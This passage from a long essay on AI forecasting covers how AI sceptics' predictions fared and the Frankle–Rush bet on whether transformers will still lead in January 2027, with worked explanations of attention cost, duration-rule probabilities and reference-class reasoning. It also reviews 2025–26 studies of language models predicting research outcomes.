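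Marcus's idea of a hybrid is also very broad. In Nautilus he counted AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold2 and Google's spell-checker as hybrids or close to it. If any neural network connected to ordinary software qualifies, his forecast that AI would need symbols could hardly have failed, since every language model runs inside ordinary software. He could make the forecast testable by specifying which part of a system has to be symbolic and how much worse the system should perform without it.

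Chollet has the best claim to have been right for the right reason. He said that a system limited to what it had learned in training would fail on new problems, and that solving them would require adapting to each one. Models made little progress on his test until they could adapt, either by adjusting their weights or by reasoning at length. The method he suggested, searching for programs in a hand-built language, did worse, although reasoning models also search, through possible explanations in words.

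LeCun has the weakest claim to having been right, because he was the most specific about what should replace language models. He recommended giving up autoregressive generation and relying less on reinforcement learning, but developers kept autoregressive generation and greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning. His world models may still turn out better for robots, where text is less useful and a wrong action can break something.

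All three were right that training larger networks on more text would not be enough by itself, but they underestimated how much developers could add without replacing the network. A forecaster in 2022 who expected language models to stall until someone found a replacement for the network would have failed to predict most of the progress of the next four years.

### Where they stood in late 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind. He told a seminar at New York University in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. A year later he saw no viable path from language models to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 Marcus disputed the claim that Astra was AGI. He favours combining language models with classical AI, but told Communications of the ACM that even that combination would not be enough.

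OpenAI took the opposite view and declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's score of 99.9 per cent, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. The foundation called Astra a major milestone but disagreed that it was AGI. Its statement, which Chollet and others reviewed, reads "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation's reason is that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world often lacks.

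Earlier in 2026, the foundation had described a more general limit in *ARC-AGI-3*. It argued that reasoning models could automate work in a field only if they already knew enough about it and had an exact way to check whether an answer was correct, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence against this limit, though the games do signal when a level is complete.

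The foundation now wants to test whether AI systems can innovate in open-ended ways and improve themselves. It describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that needs new tests as models improve. That is a sensible way to design tests, but then no score on an existing test would show that the sceptics were wrong.

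## The wager on whether transformers will still lead in January 2027

LeCun wanted to replace the way language models generate text. Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on a narrower question about the network inside those models. In 2022 Frankle was chief scientist of MosaicML, a start-up that trained models for other companies. Rush taught at Cornell Tech and worked at Hugging Face, a company best known for its Transformers software library.

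### The terms

Frankle has bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush has bet that it will not. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market that follows the wager, quotes the proposition. Rush discussed the bet on 4 October 2022 in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022). It was probably made that year, because he traced it partly to a talk he was writing on how transformers had changed in their first five years.

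The proposition doesn't list the benchmarks or define "Transformer-like", and one Manifold user complained that the wager's own page gave no details. Another user reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, which are networks divided into parts called experts, only a few of which process each token. Rush basically answered that such a model counts as a transformer if its experts are transformers. In 2022 he was unsure whether diffusion models, which produce their output by gradually removing noise, would count if they consisted mostly of attention layers. He said he would have to talk to Frankle about it, so the two men seem to settle such questions themselves.

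Rush took the "no" side because of S4, a new kind of network doing well on several tasks, and because he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically different. But he already expected to lose. He had concluded in his talk that nothing important about the transformer's core had changed in five years. He said that companies plan very large training runs years ahead and avoid risky changes, and that chip makers would build their hardware around the transformer, which would make rivals even harder to try.

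### Attention and its cost

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which Brooks counted among the origins of his next big thing, introduced the transformer as a network for translation. Earlier translation networks mostly worked through a sentence in order, while a transformer relates every word directly to every other word.

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token in the text, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. Google Research's *Transformer* gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", in which the network can use "river" to determine the meaning of "bank". If "bank" gets a score of 3 with "river", 1 with "crossing" and 0 with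 "arrived", and the other words are ignored, the weights are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, so "river" gets 84 per cent of the weight.

The network needs a score for every pair of tokens. Four tokens need 4 × 4 = 16 scores, eight need 64, and 100,000 need 10 billion. Doubling the text quadruples the number of scores, so the computation is called quadratic. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, but that just halves the number. It also has to store the keys and values, which *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts at about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a million tokens of text. The paper also cites a proof that, if a widely used conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can compute attention in less than quadratic time, so a network that scales better would have to compute something different.

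Frankle said in Gradient Dissent's *Jonathan Frankle* that there was little reason to replace attention, because it was very effective and used little compute compared with the rest of a large model. A rough count of operations supports him for short texts. With n tokens and d numbers per token, a standard layer does about 4n²d operations on attention's scores and averages and about 24nd² on everything else. In a network as wide as GPT-3, where d is 12,288, attention's share is under 3 per cent for 2,000 tokens and reaches half at about 74,000. Models now often handle texts longer than that, and reasoning models write long ones themselves, so Frankle's argument has weakened since he made it.

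### Networks that avoid the cost

A state-space model such as S4 reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. At each token it computes

new state = A × old state + B × token,

where A and B are tables of learned numbers. Twice as much text needs only twice as many updates. Older recurrent networks also worked in order, but they were slow to train because each step had to wait for the previous one. The designers of S4 found a way to rewrite the whole sequence of updates as a single calculation that suits modern chips.

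Linear attention starts from the transformer instead. If Q, K and V are tables holding all the queries, keys and values, ordinary attention first multiplies Q by K, which produces the enormous table of scores. It then converts the scores to weights and multiplies them by V. Without the conversion step, the order of multiplication no longer matters, and the network can combine K and V first:

(Q × Kᵀ) × V = Q × (Kᵀ × V)

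(The raised T means that the table's rows and columns are swapped.) With 100,000 tokens and 128 numbers per token, the table on the left has 10 billion entries and the one on the right has 128 × 128 = 16,384. A language model can keep the smaller table as a running total and add to it at each token.

In a December talk published by Latent Space (2024), the computer scientist Dan Fu recalled that the first versions of linear attention, around 2020, gave worse results than standard attention and often ran more slowly in practice. Later designs did much better. RWKV, a recurrent network trained at sizes up to 14 billion parameters, performed about as well as transformers of similar size.

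The remaining weakness is memory. A fixed-size state can't hold everything in a long text, so the network has to discard some of it before the question arrives. When researchers gave 16 recurrent language models the same text twice before they answered, scores on six tasks rose by an average of 11 points. A transformer avoids this problem because it can look back at any earlier token, but this makes its computation grow quadratically with the length of the text.

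### Hybrids

Several open models combine the two designs, using full attention in some layers and a method that needs less computation in the others.

| Model | Released | Cheaper layers for each full attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (AI21 Labs) | March 2024 | 7 |
| MiniMax-01 (MiniMax) | January 2025 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 3 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | October 2025 | 3 |

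A hybrid with three less compute-intensive layers for each full-attention layer computes a quarter as many attention scores as an ordinary transformer, so it can process twice as much text with the same number of scores. That number still grows with the square of the text's length. Not all developers have moved toward hybrids. MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer for its next main model, M2, in October 2025.

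Switching away from transformers also now takes less training than Rush assumed in 2022. Researchers can take a trained transformer, replace its attention with linear attention and retrain it briefly. One team did this with a Llama model of 405 billion parameters. Earlier conversion methods had left converted models behind the originals on a test of general knowledge. The team closed 78 per cent of that gap, but the original model still scored higher.

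Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the best closed models are hybrids. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI called the model "Transformer-style" and withheld further details of its design. To explain what happens when someone uploads a book to a model, Fu started with Google's Gemini as his example but switched to Meta's Llama because Google hadn't said how Gemini worked.

### An outside-view estimate

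Frankle defended his side mostly with an outside view. He told Latent Space in May 2023 that convolutional networks were still in use and that recurrent networks had lasted for decades. He added that transformers had already lasted six years, so "what's another four years at this point?"

His examples show that designs survive for a long time, but the bet is about which design leads. Recurrent networks are decades old, yet they led in machine translation for only about three years before the transformer beat them. Convolutional networks had led in image recognition for about eight years when Google's image transformer caught up with them in 2020. Compared with these, a lead of nine and a half years for the transformer would be unusually long.

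A simple rule, usually credited to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, turns Frankle's remark into a probability. If something has lasted t years, the chance that it will last at least s more is

t ÷ (t + s).

The rule assumes that the forecaster sees the thing at a random moment in its lifetime and knows only its age. The fraction of the lifetime that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A thing that has lasted t years will last at least s more if that fraction is no more than t ÷ (t + s), so the chance of this is also t ÷ (t + s). For Frankle's six years and four more, the chance is 6 ÷ 10, or 60 per cent.

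The transformer paper appeared on 12 June 2017. When Rush discussed the bet in October 2022, the transformer was 5.3 years old and the bet had 4.2 years left, which gives 56 per cent. By mid-May 2024, the transformer was 6.9 years old and the bet had 2.6 years left, which gives about 72 per cent.

These estimates depend on when the lead began. The 2017 paper set records only in translation. Transformers began to lead on most other language tests in late 2018, after Google released a model called BERT. Counting from then lowers the estimates to about 49 and 68 per cent.

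The assumption that the bet was made at a random moment in the transformer's lead is also doubtful, because Rush made it just after a promising rival had appeared. That could mean the lead was closer to its end than the rule implies. But promising rivals appear often. When the interviewers mentioned a newer one in 2023, Frankle answered that "there's always buzz about something" and that he preferred to see what people built on.

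### What forecasters thought

In May 2024 two Metaculus users, will_aldred and elifland, posted a question on whether transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks on the wager's date. The table compares stored copies of the forecasts with the rule, which counts from June 2017.

| Date | Site | Forecast | Duration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 77% |
| Between February and September 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 81–87% |
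| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 86% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 88% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 93% |

The Metaculus forecasters first gave transformers a slightly lower chance of still leading than the rule implied, and later a much higher one. Some increase was inevitable, because rivals had less time left to take over. The forecasters apparently had other reasons for confidence too, though only 13 people took part in 2024 and 19 in late 2025.

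One likely reason is that few developers were trying to replace the transformer. A Manifold trader who had bet on Rush's side sold his position because he expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new designs and work on reinforcement learning instead. Another trader, commenting on a similar Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, doubted that laboratories would risk a large training run on a new design. Rush had given the same reason for expecting to lose.

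The wording of the two questions can't explain why Manifold's figures are so much lower. The Metaculus question is about "transformer models" and the Manifold question is about a "Transformer-like model". Every transformer is transformer-like, so the Manifold forecast should be at least as high as the Metaculus one. If hybrids count as transformer-like but not as transformers, it should be higher.

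Traders may still have worried about an unexpected ruling. Abhinav Venigalla, a colleague of Frankle's, told him in the 2023 interview that much of the bet depended on what counts as attention. Frankle asked in reply whether even a plain, fully connected network was "just a transformer with very simple attention". If Rush accepted that view, Frankle could hardly lose. A strict judge might instead rule that a model is no longer like a transformer if it has seven layers that use less computation for every full attention layer.

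Lowering a forecast from 98 to 64 per cent because of this worry would take, for example, an even chance that the leading models are hybrids and a two-in-three chance that the judges would then exclude them. The second figure looks much too high given Rush's lenient answer about mixtures of experts.

A market with a stricter definition supports the same conclusion. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the parts a model must have to count as transformer-like and the changes it may include. It stood at only 63 per cent in October 2025. This is weak evidence, because the market had about ten traders and covers a date one year after the wager's.

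A lack of interest among traders is probably a better explanation. Someone who bought "yes" at 64 per cent in April 2026 would make a 56 per cent profit if Frankle won, so anyone who agreed with Metaculus had good reason to buy. But the profit was in play money, and only 129 people had traded in the market.

### The position in October 2026

As of 7 October 2026, the wager has 86 days left, and the duration rule now gives Frankle a 98 per cent chance of winning. That figure alone is not very informative, because the rule favours any leader this close to the end.

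Rush could still win if a different kind of network took the lead on most language benchmarks by January. Companies usually need months to train and test a large model, so such a network would probably have to exist already. He could also win if a company revealed that its leading model was a hybrid and Frankle agreed that it was too different from a transformer to count as one. If the companies don't publish their designs, the two men will have to decide what to assume about them.

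## How base rates and technical arguments can be combined

The duration rule uses only the age of the current leader, so anyone can apply it to the wager without arguing about which past cases to count. But most forecasts about AI approaches need a reference class, and a forecaster can usually find several that lead to different predictions.

### Three reference classes for one question

Suppose someone asks in 2010 whether neural networks will succeed, meaning overtake other approaches on most of the problems AI researchers work on.

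She might look at approaches that people had promoted as ways to reach general intelligence, such as rule-based reasoning, hand-coded knowledge and artificial life, none of which had reached it. If she lists 48 such projects (an invented number), all failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 50 chance of success. If she groups the same projects into 12 approaches, the rule gives 1 in 14. Reaching general intelligence is also a harder test than the one in her question, since symbolic AI led the field for decades without passing it.

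Most researchers had abandoned neural networks. Abandoned approaches usually stay abandoned, but statistical models of language came back in the 1980s after specialists had dismissed them. It is hard to count how often this happens, because histories tend to cover the ideas that were revived and leave out the rest. A forecaster might guess that 1 in 14 abandoned approaches comes back.

Methods that improve with computing power had a much better record. By 2010 they had won in chess and speech recognition, and by Laplace's rule, two wins out of two imply a 3 in 4 chance of winning the next contest. But neural networks had competitors that also improved with computing power. If there were three such methods, including neural networks, and a forecaster had no reason to prefer one, she would give each a 1 in 4 chance of winning.

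Her estimate therefore ranges from 2 to 25 per cent, depending on the class. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the base rates don't show which class to use.

The reference class based on computing power seems correct today partly because we know what happened. Forecasters could have used it in 2010, since Moravec had argued in 1998 that decades of slow progress on weak computers were a poor guide to the future. But to prefer it then, they needed some reason to think that computing power determined which approaches succeeded, and that reason would already be a technical argument about how the methods work.

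### Yudkowsky's limits on the outside view

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complains about "reference class tennis", but he starts with experiments in which the outside view works very well. Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work, they said one day before the deadline, so their past experience would have given a better forecast than their own estimate. In another study, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

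He compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. Past draws are a good guide to the next one if there are many of them and it resembles them as closely as they resemble each other, because the same causes are then probably at work. A student's next essay meets these conditions, but the arrival of self-improving AI doesn't, since it differs from the invention of farming at least as much as farming differs from the evolution of brains.

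Yudkowsky showed that he too could choose a reference class that supported his view. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which implies that forecasts of little change will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled one class and not the others.

He objected even more to people who used the outside view to end a discussion. The experiments show that students should ignore their detailed plans, but they don't show that someone comparing AI with farming should ignore arguments about how AI works. He suspected that people often start with a conclusion, find a reference class that supports it, and then treat further argument as showing off. He suggested listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the new one.

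Hanson replied that some kinds of argument tend to be weak without people noticing. He reasonably wanted to examine how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served others who relied on them. Yudkowsky gives good reasons for putting little weight on a base rate from a few dissimilar cases, but a poor base rate doesn't make the technical argument any better. Yudkowsky's own guess that a desktop computer could run a human-level mind came from reasoning about causes. Sometimes neither kind of evidence is good, and the forecaster should then be very unsure.

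### Kokotajlo's case for dropping the term

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people meant by "outside view". Besides counting similar cases, they meant extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting claims that sound weird. He also listed extending a trend as an inside view when someone had argued for using that particular trend. He put one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive on both lists.

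Kokotajlo thought other methods were benefiting from the good reputation that reference classes had gained from experiments and forecasting tournaments. A person who says that something is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. He also criticised the popular method of making an outside-view estimate and an inside-view estimate and then averaging them by intuition, because he thought the tournaments didn't support it.

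He wanted people to name the method they were using. In his terms, Sutton's four contests are a reference class, while Hanson's four jumps in growth are closer to an analogy because the cases are so few and so different. Relying on the AAAI survey is deferring to experts, and relying on Kaplan's formula is extrapolating a trend. More precise names help because the methods fail in different ways. For example, a trend can stop, and experts can all make the same mistake.

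One critic replied that most items on the list do belong together because they are forms of statistical reasoning. Someone who defers to experts assumes that experts are usually right about their own field, and someone who throws away a flyer about a secret cancer cure assumes that such flyers are usually wrong. Neither needs a theory of the subject. The critic conceded that averaging several methods doesn't fit this description. Another reader kept both terms, using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning about mechanisms.

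The same critic thought that people still neglect base rates because a detailed argument is more satisfying and lets them show more knowledge. His example was a claim that AI programs had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive once computers match the human brain's power. Moravec had compared the machines of the late 1980s to insects, and Bostrom had said much the same about those of the 1970s. The critic thought these earlier comparisons should make people suspicious of the newer claim. Someone replied that "insect-level" had often just meant "pretty dumb", and that Bostrom had been right that early computers were too small, which was the more important point.

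Kokotajlo said he loved reference classes, so he and his critics mostly disagreed about vocabulary. Anyone who still uses the terms "outside view" and "inside view" should say which cases or trend they mean.

### Putting both views into one calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a base rate with a technical argument. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

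A chance of 1 in 14 is the same as odds of 1 to 13.

The evidence in 2010 might be that neural networks had matched Microsoft's speech recogniser within months and were improving with more data and faster computers. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of seeing all this was 60 per cent if neural networks were going to win, and 3 per cent if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 3 = 20. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 13 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 13, a probability of 20 ÷ 33, or 61 per cent.

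The table shows the same calculation for each starting chance, and for weaker evidence with a ratio of 5. All the starting chances and ratios are invented.

| Reference class | Chance before the evidence | After evidence with a ratio of 20 | After evidence with a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted as the road to general intelligence | 1 in 50 | 29% | 9% |
| Once abandoned | 1 in 14 | 61% | 28% |
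| Improves with computing power | 1 in 4 | 87% | 63% |

Even fairly strong evidence leaves the three estimates far apart. A forecaster who started at 1 in 4 would need a likelihood ratio of 27 to reach 90 per cent, and one who started at 1 in 50 would need a ratio of 441. Someone who can't choose a reference class could average the three starting chances, which gives about 11 per cent. A ratio of 20 would raise this to 72 per cent.

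The outside view provides the starting probability. The inside view provides most of the likelihood ratio, because a forecaster has to know how a method works to judge whether an approach that will eventually fail could have produced the same results. Past cases also help estimate that ratio. Symbolic AI and expert systems both had early success on small problems, so such success is common in approaches that later stall and should move the odds very little. *rTaste* (2026) cites a finding that language models are strongly biased towards approving research proposals, so their approval is also weak evidence.

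A forecaster can easily count the same fact twice. If she chose the class based on computing power because she had noticed neural networks improving on faster machines, she has already used that fact. Suppose it accounts for a factor of 4 out of the 20. Applied to the starting estimate of 1 in 14, this factor gives odds of 4 to 13, or 24 per cent, which is almost the 1 in 4 that she got by choosing the narrower class. She should then apply only the remaining factor of 5 to the narrower class, which gives 63 per cent instead of 87. A forecaster who started from 1 in 14 and used all the evidence would get 61 per cent, so the two would hardly disagree. Some arguments about reference classes are about whether to count a fact when choosing the class or afterwards.

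### Testing judgement on research ideas

There are too few whole approaches to test whether anyone is good at this, but researchers have tested predictions about much smaller ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safety training, and asked which method in each pair had done better on most of a set of three or more benchmarks.

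Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), no better than tossing a coin. Counting only the best person on each topic raises this to 60.0 per cent, but Wen and colleagues chose the best people by their scores on these same pairs. They also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It scored 64.4 per cent, which is only seven more pairs than the experts' majority vote, and luck could explain a good part of that difference in such a small sample.

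The larger test is more convincing. The system was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 pairs, compared with about 51 per cent without the training. Training the model to write out its reasons before answering gave 48 per cent. To be scored as right, the model had to give the same answer when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order, so a model guessing separately each time would have scored 25 per cent.

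Learning from many past results therefore helped much more than explicit reasoning did. This somewhat supports the outside view, though the model may also have learned something about why methods work. The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas (63.6 per cent). Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time.

In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested how well such experience transfers to other subjects. They trained a small model on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1 per cent on new pairs of the same kind, compared with 61.1 per cent for the much larger GPT-5. On other subjects, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, none of the trained versions reached 50 per cent,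 and the best were only slightly ahead of GPT-5.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing base rates with technical knowledge, in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running AI models. A simple statistical method predicted each new result from the most similar past ones, much as a forecaster using the outside view would. The language model Claude Opus 5 predicted results from a description of the experiment, which is closer to an inside view, although its training data presumably included reports of similar experiments. They also gave Claude the records.

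The table shows how well each method ranked the new experiments, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Each figure is the average of five tests.

| Where the past records came from | Similar past results only | Claude without records | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same research setting | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Other research settings | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

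With records from the same setting, the statistical method beat Claude alone in four of the five tests, losing only the one in which it had just 34 past records. With records from other settings, it lost all five. This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's barrel. But his argument is not a reason to discard the records, and Claude produced the best ranking in all ten tests when it had them.

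A base rate from a poorly matched class can mislead. Muon is a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Variants of it had mostly helped in other settings, so the statistical method predicted that one would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 on the researchers' scale. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude, without seeing any records, had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

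Technical knowledge alone is still a limited guide. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading models could predict the effects of 288 ideas on eight competition tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether an idea would help or hurt, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in results.

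Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. For a typical change of 2 units, the best model predicted about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will underestimate the results that turn out to be extreme, so this doesn't show a bias towards caution. Their figures imply that Claude was slightly too bold. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61 against the results, and 0.49 ÷ 0.61 is 0.8, so when it predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change averaged about 0.8. Moving its estimates towards the average of the class, as Kahneman and Tversky advised, would have helped.

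It also matters whether forecasters can tell which of their forecasts are reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts were right only about 20 per cent of the time, and models between 14 and 26 per cent. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent either way. If AI researchers can also tell which questions they can answer, which the tests on AI ideas don't settle, their confident forecasts deserve more weight than their average score suggests.

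### Why small ideas may be a poor guide to whole approaches

These tests compare ideas using the computers, data and benchmarks of the day, all of which can change completely before an approach succeeds. Someone who judged every experiment correctly in 1970 would have concluded that nobody could get a multilayer network to do much on the machines available, and could still have had no idea how well such networks would do in 2012.

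Researchers also choose problems for these tests that they can score quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts at designing experiments for eight AI research problems. Each problem fitted on a single graphics processor and came with a clear score. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human on each problem (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

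They also supplied the problems, so they didn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on. People who choose an approach have to make that judgement first. In a sample of 540 solutions by models, none contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Good judgement about combining and adjusting known methods is useful, but someone who has it may not recognise the beginnings of a new approach.

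The number of examples is another obstacle. Wen's system learned from 6,000 pairs, and nearly all the ideas in these studies are variations within machine learning. There are far fewer whole approaches to AI, and their outcomes are not independent, since the same faster computers helped several of them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, came closer to forecasting whole directions. Across 52 topics, they gave models a research community's papers up to a certain date and compared the ideas the models proposed with later papers. But researchers can take up an idea that later fails, as many did with expert systems. Vague proposals are also easier to match with later papers. One older model scored higher than GPT-4.1 but made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues couldn't say how much of its advantage came from that breadth.

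A more useful test would be to ask forecasters for probabilities on questions broader than the result of a single experiment but narrower than the success of a whole approach, such as whether most leading language models will use full attention in every layer three years from now. Researchers could collect dozens of these forecasts at once, along with the reference class and technical argument behind each. They would have to wait a few years for the results, and companies would have to disclose enough about their models for the forecasts to be scored.
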